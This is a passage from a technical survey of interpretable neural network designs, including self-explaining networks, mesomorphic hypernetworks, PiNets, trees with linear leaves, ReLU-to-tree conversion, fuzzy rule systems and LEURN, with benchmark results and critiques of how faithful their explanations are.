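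On handwritten digits, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On the COMPAS data, a SENN reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. A moderate penalty often improved accuracy. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of 78.6% was typical of small networks, according to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but well below what CoDA Nets later achieved.

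The explanations also became more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the features. SENN explanations changed much less than those of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. For two people in the COMPAS data whose records differed only in whether they were African American, the network trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations than the one trained without it.

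The faithfulness test for SENNs is weaker evidence. It removes a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and measures how far the predicted probability falls. The other coefficients stay the same, so the score must fall by exactly the feature's contribution. A generator that used x₂ to compute the coefficient of x₁ would still pass, because the test ignores the effect of x₂ on that coefficient.

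The penalty also does not protect learned concepts. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and searched for small changes to an image that would alter the concepts but not the predicted digit. In one example, they altered a 9 so that its concept values resembled those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9 and the coefficients barely changed. Across the test set, altered images were often closer in concept values to an image of another digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. A similar attack worked on PrototypeDL, a network whose coefficients are the same for every image. This weakness disappears when the features are the pixels themselves, since a small change to the image is then a small change to the features.

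### Mesomorphic networks

In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (NeurIPS 2024), Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka keep the original columns of the table as features. The word "mesomorphic" comes from chemistry, where it describes a substance between a solid and a liquid, such as a liquid crystal. Their networks are likewise both deep and linear.

The generator is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another model. For a table with 20 columns and three classes, it outputs 20 coefficients and a constant term for each class, or 63 numbers in total. Kadra and colleagues train it to minimise the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of these numbers. The penalty favours explanations with few large coefficients.

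They tested the design on 35 classification data sets with between 690 and 539,383 rows and between 5 and 7,201 features. The rivals included TabResNet, which is the same network with an ordinary output layer, and CatBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. Kadra and colleagues tuned every method. These are the test AUCs for six of the data sets:

| Data set | Logistic regression | TabResNet | CatBoost | Mesomorphic network |
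|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Jungle chess positions | 0.800 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| Speech sounds | 0.802 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Census income | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.913 |
| Flight delays | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.724 | 0.680 |
| Employee access at Amazon | 0.854 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.865 |

Across all the data sets, the mesomorphic network ranked significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees, and its rank didn't differ significantly from those of TabResNet and CatBoost. But CatBoost had the higher AUC on 20 of the 33 data sets with a score for both, and the mesomorphic network had the higher AUC on 9. The comparison with TabResNet is a better test of how much the linear output layer reduces performance, and the reduction looks small.

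Kadra and colleagues evaluated the explanations with XAI-Bench, a benchmark with three synthetic data sets and several measures of explanation quality. One measure, infidelity, is how badly the contributions predict the change in output when the features change, so lower is better. Another, Shapley correlation, is how closely the contributions follow Shapley values. The mesomorphic network and Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP, applied here to TabResNet) each had the best score in 7 of 15 comparisons, counting ties.

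| Synthetic data | Infidelity, mesomorphic | Infidelity, Kernel SHAP | Shapley correlation, mesomorphic | Shapley correlation, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Nonlinear | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.741 | 0.999 |
| Piecewise | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

The second measure favours a method that estimates Shapley values. Still, the two measures agree only when the data are linear, in which case a hypernetwork is unnecessary.

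Speed is a clear advantage. On the census data, the mesomorphic network took 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 for SHAP applied to TabResNet.

Kadra and colleagues also believe that the hypernetwork learns by itself to give similar linear models to neighbouring inputs. They tested this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, which the network separated perfectly. When they applied each point's linear model to its nearest neighbours, it classified 84% correctly with 10 neighbours per class and 77% with 200. Both results are well above chance, but each linear model describes its neighbourhood only roughly, since it misclassifies about a sixth of even the closest points.

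### Why the sparsity penalty can make things worse

Hammer and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty encourages a generator to make only one coefficient nonzero. Their example doesn't quite show this, because its coefficients of 7 and 0 have a penalty of 7, while the true coefficients have a penalty of only 4. But the argument holds for coefficients of 0 and 3.5, whose penalty of 3.5 is the lowest possible for an output of 14 at (2, 4). In general, the exact explanation with the lowest penalty uses only the feature with the largest absolute value, whatever its real effect.

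If every feature lies between −1 and 1, the penalty is lowest when the constant term supplies the whole output, because the constant term is penalised like any other coefficient. Kadra and colleagues standardise their features, so many values fall in this range. With two independent, normally distributed features, both are in the range in nearly half of all rows. With 20 such features, all of them are almost never in the range at once, and the penalty instead favours using a single feature with a large absolute value.

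Hammer and colleagues observed a collapse into the constant term in an experiment with two features and 2,000 training rows. They knew the true function, so they could compare the coefficients at one point with its actual slopes:

| | True function | Mesomorphic network | With local fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |
| Constant term | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
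| Coefficient of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

The original network predicted almost as well as the true function, yet its explanation gave both features practically no effect.

The method addresses this with a local fidelity penalty. For each training row, it creates nearby points by moving part of the way towards other rows with the same class or a similar outcome. It penalises the squared difference between the network's output at each new point and the output of the original row's linear model there. In the example with coefficients 7 and 0 at (2, 4), moving to (2, 5) raises the network's output to 17, but the original linear model still gives 14, for a squared error of 9. The coefficients 1 and 3 give 17, with no error.

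This has the same aim as the SENN penalty. Hammer and colleagues avoid the gradient because it can pick up noise at very small scales, and because penalising it requires differentiating twice, which is slow and uses a lot of memory. They kept the L1 penalty, which still helped accuracy.

On public data sets, their penalty made the explanations of mesomorphic networks more reliable and also raised the networks' average AUC. It typically cut the mismatch between neighbouring points by a factor of 50 to 100. This was measured on rows held out of training, but the mismatch is the same quantity that training minimised. The synthetic experiment is more independent evidence because its true slopes are known, though the table describes only one point. Because the new points lie between rows of the same class, the penalty mostly tests the coefficients within a class, whereas a rejected loan applicant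 wants to know what would move them into the other class.

### PiNets

A SENN with learned concepts has two opaque parts, one that produces the concepts and one that produces the coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that an ordinary network has only one opaque part and also combines learned features linearly in its last layer. PiNets use features specified by the user instead of learned concepts, and these features can differ from the generator's input. For example, the generator could take a satellite image as input while the explanation refers to a table of land-use statistics.

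An encoder first extracts information from the input. A decoder turns it into coefficients, one per feature. Lobet and Chiaromonte call applying these to the features a "second look" at the data. They also set out four criteria for an explanation, which they illustrate with a photograph of a cat beside a litter box:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | The explanation highlights the relevant part, here the cat |
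| Aligned | The coefficients directly construct the prediction |
| Robust | The coefficients don't depend on context, such as the litter box |
| Sufficient | The highlighted part is enough to recover the prediction |

"Aligned" here describes the explanation, not weight-input alignment. Lobet and Chiaromonte say that B-cos networks do not meet their requirement, because the linear model appears only after someone collapses all the layers, instead of being the network's last step.

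Robustness comes closest to addressing the objection about hidden decisions. A generator could detect the litter box and highlight the cat in response. To check for this, Lobet and Chiaromonte multiply the image by its own coefficients, which fades out everything the explanation didn't highlight, and run the network again. If the prediction changes, the explanation was insufficient or the generator relied on something it didn't highlight. One version of PiNets adds a penalty during training for any difference between the coefficients from the two runs.

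One test of PiNets used synthetic images with a square, triangle or circle in some of the four quadrants. The network had to detect whether an image contained a triangle, so the correct explanation was the triangle's pixels. Thirty networks of each version were trained on up to 1,000 images each and compared with Grad-CAM.

The decoder mattered most. With a simple decoder that ignored the layout of the image, PiNets classified the images accurately, but their explanations located the triangles little better than chance, even though the explanations met the alignment criterion perfectly. The simple decoder could pass an answer from the encoder directly to the coefficients, which is another case of the hidden decision, this time in a trained image network.

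With a convolutional decoder, which builds up each coefficient from nearby parts of the image, the explanations picked out the triangles and were better than Grad-CAM's. When Lobet and Chiaromonte first chose the best cut-off for turning each map into a yes or no per pixel, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with further changes. Averaging ten networks was enough, and the average is still a single linear model for each input. The penalty on the second set of coefficients was also enough, and it made predictions more stable when the network ran again on the highlighted pixels. Training with the correct pixels marked in just 25 images gave the best explanations, which were almost perfect. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

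In a second experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to predict how many pixels in satellite images of floods were under water, without labels marking where the water was. They compared its coefficients with the map from a similar network trained on hand-drawn flood maps. The PiNet detected 80% of the flooded area and the other network 90%. The overlap between predicted and actual water, divided by their combined area, was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the other network.

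That is a good result for a network trained only on totals. However, this PiNet replaced every feature with the number 1, so its output was the sum of its coefficients. The generator had already classified each pixel as water or not, and the linear model only added up the results. The map shows where the network detected water, but the linear model doesn't show how the generator recognized it.

### Tighter limits on the coefficients

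Penalties discourage misleading coefficients but don't rule them out. *A Locally Adaptive Interpretable Regression* (2020) limits the generator more directly. The method first fits an ordinary linear regression, which estimates each coefficient and its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A network then picks a percentile for each coefficient within its range of uncertainty. If the coefficient for floor area is 2.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the 97.5th percentile is about 2.7. A coefficient of 7 would be 45 standard errors above the estimate. The explanation stays close to a regression that analysts can check, but the model can adapt only a little when the true effects vary widely.

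*LiD-GLM* (2026) similarly starts from a regression and limits how fast its nonlinear parts can change. How far the coefficients keep their usual meaning depends on this limit. An adjustment after training ensures that only one set of coefficients fits the model. On moderately nonlinear data, the method closed the accuracy gap between regression and unrestricted machine learning.

*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) takes sparsity further than an L1 penalty does. One network, the selector, chooses a few features for each patient, and a second, the predictor, makes the prediction from those features alone. This stops the predictor from using anything the explanation leaves out, but the choice of features can itself carry information. For example, the selector could predict whether a patient is ill, then keep their age if so and their weight if not. The predictor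 could then tell the two cases apart by which feature it received, without using the feature's value. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that popular methods that train a selector and a predictor together allow this encoding. Its test, EVAL-X, can detect the encoding by evaluating the selected features with a separate predictor, trained to make the best prediction from any subset of the input.

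Another option is to fit the coefficients to data instead of generating them. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) start with TabICLv2, a network that predicts the labels of new rows from labelled examples without further training. They fit one linear model to its predictions for the whole table. For each new row, they find the training rows whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to its own and fit a second linear model to the first one's errors on those rows. The new row's coefficients are the sum of the two models' coefficients.

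The local coefficients have to fit many rows at once, so they can't encode the answer for just one. In 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. But the local model's constant term isn't penalized, so if the sparsity penalty reduces all the local coefficients to zero, the entire local correction goes into a baseline that isn't attributed to any feature. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how each feature affected the choice of similar rows or the coefficients fitted to them.

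## Tree-structured networks with a linear model at each leaf

A generator can hide a decision because it is free to produce new coefficients for every input. A tree with linear leaves has a fixed list of linear models and can only choose among them. It tests the input at each inner node, follows the branch for "yes" or "no", and applies the linear model at the leaf it reaches. The smallest such tree has one test and two leaves:

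| Test | Leaf model |
|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 | 2x₁ + 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | −x₁ + 3x₂ |

At (1, 2) the output is 3, the sum of a contribution of 2 from x₁ and a constant term of 1. At (−1, 2) the other leaf applies, and the output is 7, the sum of contributions of 1 and 6. As in Eisenberg and colleagues' method, each leaf's coefficients have to fit many rows at once, unless the tree has so many leaves that a leaf covers only one row.

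A reader needs both the path and the leaf model to understand a prediction. For example, the output is 1.02 at (0.01, 2) and 6.01 at (−0.01, 2). The sign of x₁ causes nearly all of this difference by changing the path, but the contribution of x₁ in the leaf models is only 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

### Hierarchical mixtures of experts

The tree above uses hard routing, meaning that each input follows a single path. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994) uses soft routing, in which every input reaches every leaf to some degree. Each inner node assigns its branches probabilities that sum to 1. A leaf's weight is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average of the outputs of all the leaf models, or "experts".

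To soften the example, replace the test with the probability sigmoid(1.386x₁), which gives the first leaf a weight of 0.8 at x₁ = 1. The output at (1, 2) is then

0.8(2x₁ + 1) + 0.2(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.8 = 3.4

This linear model is exact for the input if the two probabilities are treated as fixed, but it differs from both leaves' models. For example, x₂ contributes 1.2 even though the more heavily weighted leaf ignores it. At x₁ = 2, the weights shift to 0.94 and 0.06 and the coefficients to about 1.82 and 0.18. Because the coefficients change with the input, there is no longer a short list of models to inspect. A soft tree is a generator whose coefficients must be weighted averages of the leaves' coefficients. In the example, the coefficient of x₁ always lies between −1 and 2.

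Soft routing also makes the gradient differ from the averaged coefficients. Raising x₁ from 1 moves some weight to the first leaf, whose output of 3 is lower than the other leaf's 5, so the tree's output rises at a rate of about 0.96 rather than the averaged coefficient of 1.4. In a tree ten levels deep, the average covers 1,024 leaves. Reporting only the most probable leaf would be simpler, but it wouldn't match the tree's prediction. In the example above, that leaf gives 3 and the tree gives 3.4.

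Jordan and Jacobs trained these trees with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure. It alternates between estimating how likely each leaf is to have produced each training row and refitting the leaves and gates with those estimates as weights. Suppose the true outcome at (1, 2) is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The first leaf's prediction is off by 2 and the other leaf's is exactly right, so their shares of this row change from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.35 and 0.65. EM therefore never has to assign a row entirely to one leaf. Jordan and Jacobs compared the procedure with other methods on a robot dynamics problem.

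The leaves of these networks can be any generalised linear model, including logistic regression. With logistic leaves, the tree averages probabilities instead of scores, and the average doesn't usually equal a single logistic regression on the features. The reduction to one linear model therefore holds for leaves that output linear scores.

### Training a tree that makes hard choices

Hard routing keeps the leaf models intact but makes the tests difficult to learn. Moving the threshold in the example from 0 to 0.001 changes no prediction unless a training row lies in between. The error's derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move it.

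Ordinary decision trees avoid gradients. They try many possible tests, keep the one that improves the fit most, and repeat the search within each part of the data. SIMTree, one of several designs that Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, review, also grows by recursive partitioning. Each of its leaves holds a single-index model:

output = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

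Here g is a learned curve. SIMTree is similar to a tree with linear leaves, but g makes the leaf models nonlinear. For example, if g squares the sum, doubling every feature quadruples the output. In their own qualitative ratings, Sudjianto and Zhang give SIMTree one star out of four for linearity and four for overall interpretability of single predictions. Their overall rating for understanding the whole model is 2.5, the same as for an ordinary decision tree.

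Making the tests smooth during training allows gradient descent to train them all together. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (2020) starts from an existing decision tree, copies its splits into a network, and replaces each hard threshold with an S-shaped function of adjustable steepness. With a sigmoid, an input 0.1 above the threshold goes to the "yes" branch with a weight of 52% at a steepness of 1, 73% at 10 and 99.995% at 100. Raising the steepness gradually, which is called annealing, lets the tests move early in training and makes them almost hard by the end. Switching to hard tests after training then changes the routing only for inputs close to a threshold. *TreeGrad* (2019) writes a tree from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, as a three-layer network with soft routing, and making the routing deterministic gives exactly the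 original tree's results.

With the straight-through estimate, the network makes a hard choice when it computes the prediction, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth function instead. Training therefore uses the same hard tree that later makes predictions. But the gradient belongs to a different function from the one being trained, so following it can increase the error.

*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) trains a classification tree without either approximation. An oblique tree tests weighted sums of features, such as x₁ − x₂ > 0, instead of one feature at a time. The method encodes the tree as a ReLU network called DTSemNet, which has one linear unit and two ReLU units for each test, and one output for each leaf. Only the weights of the tests are trainable. The highest output always belongs to the leaf that the hard tree would choose.

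Scoring every leaf can select the same leaf as following the tests down the tree. Suppose the root's weighted sum is 2, meaning "yes", and the next test on that branch gives −3, meaning "no". Each leaf's score adds the sizes of all sums whose signs agree with its path and all sums that aren't on its path. The leaf for "yes, no" scores 2 + 3 = 5, the leaf for "yes, yes" scores 2, and the leaf for "no" at the root scores 3. The correct leaf scores highest because every other leaf's path disagrees with at least one sum, whose size is left out of that leaf's score.

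This equivalence covers only the choice of leaf, which is enough if each leaf represents a class. A tree with linear leaves must also apply the chosen leaf's model, and switching between models is again a hard step.

### Turning a ReLU network into a tree

A trained ReLU network already contains a hard tree, because each unit amounts to a test of whether its value is positive. The activation pattern is the path, and the linear region's model is the leaf. Take two units, the second of which receives the output of the first as well as a feature:

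h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2h₁ + 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The root tests whether x₁ > x₂. If so, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, and substituting this into the second unit gives −2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1. If not, h₁ is zero and the second unit computes x₂ + 1. The network is therefore the following tree:

| x₁ > x₂? | Second test | Passed? | Leaf model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 > 0 | Yes | −x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 |
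| Yes | −2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 > 0 | No | x₁ − x₂ |
| No | x₂ + 1 > 0 | Yes | x₂ + 1 |
| No | x₂ + 1 > 0 | No | 0 |

At (3, 1) the answers are "yes" and "no", and the leaf gives 3 − 1 = 2, the same as the network's output. Unlike the tree at the start of this section, this one has no jumps in its output, because a ReLU network is continuous.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives an algorithm that repeats these substitutions layer by layer, and Villani and McBurney prove the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the same result to turn a trained network into a program that selects actions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the conversion to networks that control other systems.

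The tree grows exponentially because the second unit needs a separate test under each outcome of the first. Each further unit adds a level and can double the number of leaves, so M units produce up to 2^M leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already produces 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. He also extends the claim to smooth activation functions by treating them as having infinitely many linear pieces, but concedes that the resulting infinitely wide tree may not be useful.

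Many of the paths are impossible, and removing them doesn't change the function. Aytekin trained a network with two layers of two units to compute the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, but some paths required x to be below −1.16 and above 0.32 at once. Removing the contradictions left five:

| Range of x | Leaf model |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
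| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

A tree this small is a good explanation of the whole network. Aytekin notes that the network did not learn the symmetry of the square function, since the ranges and slopes on the two sides of zero don't match. The table also shows an error at x = 0.11, where the output is about −0.23 even though a square can't be negative. The tree also takes less computation than the network, with an average of 2 multiplications and additions per prediction instead of 16, because it applies only the linear model at the leaf it reaches.

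Comparing thresholds is enough to find the contradictions when there is a single feature. With many features, each test is an inequality in all of them, so finding an impossible path requires checking whether a set of inequalities has a solution. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that avoids this check. Like Aletheia, RENTT covers only the activation patterns that occur in the training data. If a new input has a new pattern, RENTT can add the missing branch.

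Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with an earlier exact algorithm on three small classification data sets. The trees matched the networks' outputs up to rounding error. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while the earlier algorithm's grew as the number of hidden units to the power of about 19. Extending these trends to 10,000 hidden units, they estimate that RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. They expect that images may still be too demanding.

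A tree that a computer can build in minutes can still be too large for a person to read. The tree for the FICO credit network would have 7,423 leaves even after removing the branches that no row of data reaches. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand and derive feature importances from them instead, so the reader is again interpreting coefficients. Villani and McBurney, however, claim that an equivalent tree lets us fully comprehend the network's global behaviour, which is plausible for Aytekin's tree with five leaves but hard to accept for a tree with thousands.

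Training can also limit the number of leaves. Sudjianto and Zhang penalise the weights of a ReLU network so that many become zero. For a network trained to separate two concentric circles, this left a little over ten non-trivial linear models, few enough to inspect one by one. The linear models still match the network exactly, unlike when regions are merged after training.

### Locally constant networks

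In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) design the network so that its tree is shallow. Each layer has one unit, which receives the features and the outputs of all earlier units. A network with M units gives a tree with M levels and up to 2^M leaves.

The tests in such a tree are related. In the two-unit example, the second-level tests were −2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and x₂ + 1. They differ by −2(x₁ − x₂), a multiple of the root's test, and Lee and Jaakkola prove that the same pattern holds at every depth. A network with 12 units uses only 12 lists of weights for the 4,095 tests in its tree. This sharing prevents the network from representing every possible tree of that depth, but it also lets training improve tests that few or no rows reach and makes the tree less likely to overfit.

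In the main version, each leaf holds a constant. The network computes its output as a function of the gradients of its units with respect to the features, and these gradients are fixed within a linear region. Each leaf is therefore a linear model whose coefficients are all zero, so only the path to the leaf can explain the prediction. Lee and Jaakkola also tested the underlying ReLU network with its ordinary output, which has a linear model at each leaf.

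Constant leaves bring back the training problem. When a unit is off, its gradient is zero whatever its weights are, so training gets no signal about how to change them. Lee and Jaakkola therefore anneal the activation function:

h = λ ReLU(z) + (1 − λ) ln(1 + e^z)

The second term is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Halfway through, a unit with z = −1 still has a slope of about 0.13 and can learn, while with plain ReLU its slope would be zero. Without this annealing, training failed on the HIV data below. Dropping random weights during training improved the results further, probably in part because it switches on units that would otherwise stay off.

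The experiments used five molecular datasets and trees between 2 and 12 levels deep. The table compares the two kinds of leaf with the best of three other methods for training a single tree and with a random forest, which averages many trees. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives an error.

| Task | Best rival tree | Constant leaves | Linear leaves | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
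| Blocking the enzyme BACE | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.818 | 0.869 |
| Activity against HIV | 0.636 | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.796 |
| Side effects of drugs | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Toxicity | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.839 |
| Binding strength (lower is better) | 1.530 | 1.508 | 1.627 | 1.256 |

Both versions beat the rival trees by a wide margin on all four classification tasks. Linear leaves did clearly better than constant ones on side effects and toxicity, about as well on HIV, and worse on the other two tasks. On binding strength, linear leaves also did worse than every rival tree. The comparison between linear and constant leaves on this task doesn't isolate the effect of the leaves, because the constant version could use up to four extra layers to turn the gradients into an output.

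The random forest was more accurate than either version on every task. Lee and Jaakkola closed most of this gap by keeping softplus throughout and summing the outputs of many networks, which gave an AUC of 0.874 on BACE and an error of 1.219 on binding strength. But softplus makes the regions only approximately constant, so these networks no longer correspond exactly to trees.

Even the exact trees are hard to read. Each molecule in the classification tasks has 2,048 features, which record whether it contains particular chemical substructures. One path through 12 tests can involve 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 coefficients, and a linear leaf adds another 2,048. Most features are zero for any one molecule, which shortens the sums, but every test still mixes many substructures. In *LEURN*, Aytekin (2023) says that such mixed tests and exponential branching are the main obstacles to understanding trees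 derived from neural networks, and proposes a network that learns rules about one feature at a time.

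## Networks that decompose into rules

A rule joins a condition to a consequence. Networks that decompose into rules use linear models in two ways. In some, each rule has its own linear model of the features, and the conditions determine which model applies. In others, each rule is true or false for a given input, and the output is the sum of the weights of the rules that are true, so the model is linear in the rules instead of the raw features.

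### Fuzzy rules with linear models

In *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, Takagi and Sugeno (1985) attached linear models to fuzzy conditions, which an input can meet to any degree between 0 and 1. Jang and Sun's *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* gives the example of "an appropriate number of courses" for a student to take in a semester. Four courses meet this condition to degree 1, six to degree 0.5 and eight to degree 0.1. Takagi and Sugeno applied their method to a water-cleaning process and a converter in a steelworks.

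If a rule has several conditions, their degrees are combined by multiplying them or taking the smallest. The result is the rule's firing strength. The system's output is the average of all the rules' linear models, weighted by firing strength. Take two rules for a feature x between 0 and 4:

| Condition | Linear model | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|
| x is high | 2x + 1 | x/4 |
| x is low | −x + 4 | 1 − x/4 |

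At x = 3, the rules fire at 0.75 and 0.25, so the linear model for this input is

0.75(2x + 1) + 0.25(−x + 4) = 1.25x + 1.75

and the output is 5.5. If the strengths were 0.6 and 0.2, dividing each by their total of 0.8 would give the same weights. As with soft routing in a tree, the linear model is exact only if the weights are treated as fixed.

ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system) is a fuzzy system in the form of a neural network, so it can learn from data. Its training alternates between two methods. While the firing strengths stay fixed, the output is linear in the rules' coefficients. For example, if the two rules above had the unknown models p₁x + r₁ and p₂x + r₂, the output at x = 3 would be

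2.25p₁ + 0.75r₁ + 0.75p₂ + 0.25r₂

Ordinary least squares can therefore find the best coefficients directly. Gradient descent then adjusts the curves that define "high" and "low". Jang and Sun expect this combination to train much faster than gradient descent alone.

If the rules cover every combination of conditions, their number grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that can each be low or high require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, each with a linear model that has ten coefficients and a constant. Dividing the inputs with a tree produces fewer rules, but Jang and Sun note that the resulting conditions usually don't correspond to words like "small" and "big".

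Even a short list of rules can be misleading, because different rules can produce the same output. Suppose the model for high x were 4x − 7 and the model for low x were x + 4, with the same firing strengths as before. The output would be identical for every x between 0 and 4, so no amount of data from that range could show which pair of rules is right. But the coefficient in the rule for low x would change from −1 to 1. At x = 3, the combined model would change from 1.25x + 1.75 to 3.25x − 4.25, although both give 5.5.

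*On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models* (Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith, 2000) describes a similar problem in models of systems that change over time, such as a moving vehicle. A model can predict the whole system well even if its linear models poorly match the system's behaviour near any one point. The problem is worst when the system is far from equilibrium, because the constant terms tend to dominate there and changing the coefficients barely affects the fit. Johansen and colleagues recommend constraining the linear models or fitting each one with more weight on nearby data.

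### A ReLU network as a logical theory

In a ReLU network, every condition is either true or false, and exactly one linear model applies to each input. Villani and McBurney treat each condition as a statement in propositional logic, which combines statements with "and", "or" and "not". The earlier network has the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If p stands for x₁ > x₂ and q for x₁ + x₂ > 1, its four linear regions become four rules, one of which is "if p and not q, apply 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5".

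Villani and McBurney prove that every feedforward ReLU network has a logical theory of this kind. The network's conditions generate the theory's Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra, in which two statements count as the same if the theory proves them equivalent. The theory's laws rule out impossible combinations of conditions. For example, if one unit tests x > 1 and another tests x > 0, it is a law that the first condition implies the second.

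The theory covers only the conditions that determine which linear model applies, while the coefficients come from the network's weights. The conditions are also hard to interpret, since each is an inequality that can involve every feature. A network with four layers of 40 units can need 160 such inequalities to define one region. Villani and McBurney acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is difficult.

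### LEURN

Aytekin designed LEURN so that each condition involves only one feature. Its first layer rescales the features, adds a learned number τ to each one, and applies a version of the S-shaped function tanh that has only k possible values. If k = 2 and the values are −1 and 1, the result is 1 when the feature is above −τ and −1 when it is below. The layer multiplies this result by tanh(τ) to get an embedding, a number that encodes both the threshold and which side of it the feature fell on.

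The next layer computes a new τ for each feature as a weighted sum of all the earlier embeddings plus a constant. Earlier answers therefore determine later tests. For the input (0.5, −1), a small LEURN might run the following tests, leaving out the second layer's test of x₂:

| Layer | τ | Test | Passed? | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | x₁ > −0.3 | Yes | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.4 | x₂ > −0.4 | No | −0.38 |
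| 2 | 0.29 + 2 × (−0.38) = −0.47 | x₁ > 0.47 | Yes | −0.44 |

The output layer is a linear model of the embeddings. If its weights are 2, 1 and −1, the contributions are 0.58, −0.38 and 0.44, and the score is 0.64. Raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change any of the answers, so the score stays the same. As in Lee and Jaakkola's locally constant networks, the coefficients of the raw features are all zero.

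The output layer also has a constant term, which the explanation divides equally among the rules. This makes the contributions add up to the score, but it credits each rule with a share of a number that doesn't depend on the input.

Aytekin demonstrates the explanations with census data on whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Once redundant tests are merged, the explanation for one high earner has 14 lines, one per feature. An executive job contributes the most, 0.30, and an age between 66.8 and 71.8 contributes 0.12. Some intervals are wider than the whole range of the data, so their contributions act as further constants.

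For the same person, being from the United States contributes 0.12 according to LEURN and −0.99 according to SHAP. The two methods measure different things, although Aytekin treats the difference as an error in SHAP because LEURN's contributions are exact. LEURN calculates contributions with the tests held fixed, whereas SHAP changes a feature and runs the network again, which can change the tests on other features. In the small example, raising x₂ above −0.4 changes its contribution from −0.38 to 0.38. It also changes the second test to x₁ > −1.05, whose contribution falls from 0.44 to −0.78. The score therefore drops from 0.64 to 0.18, even though the contribution of x₂ rises.

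Aytekin tested LEURN on 30 public data sets and took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper, whose data splits he followed. The table gives averages for the 20 classification data sets:

| Data sets | LEURN | CatBoost | XGBoost | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with two classes (AUC) | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.820 |
| Ten with more classes (accuracy) | 76.9% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 73.7% |

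LEURN had a lower error than CatBoost on five of the ten regression data sets and a higher error on the other five. It performed about as well as boosted trees such as CatBoost and XGBoost, and better than an ordinary network.

Testing one feature at a time makes each condition easy to read, but it doesn't reduce the number of branches. With 14 features and two possible answers per test, every layer can split the data 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways. LEURN's explanations are short because each covers only one prediction.

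### Truth tables

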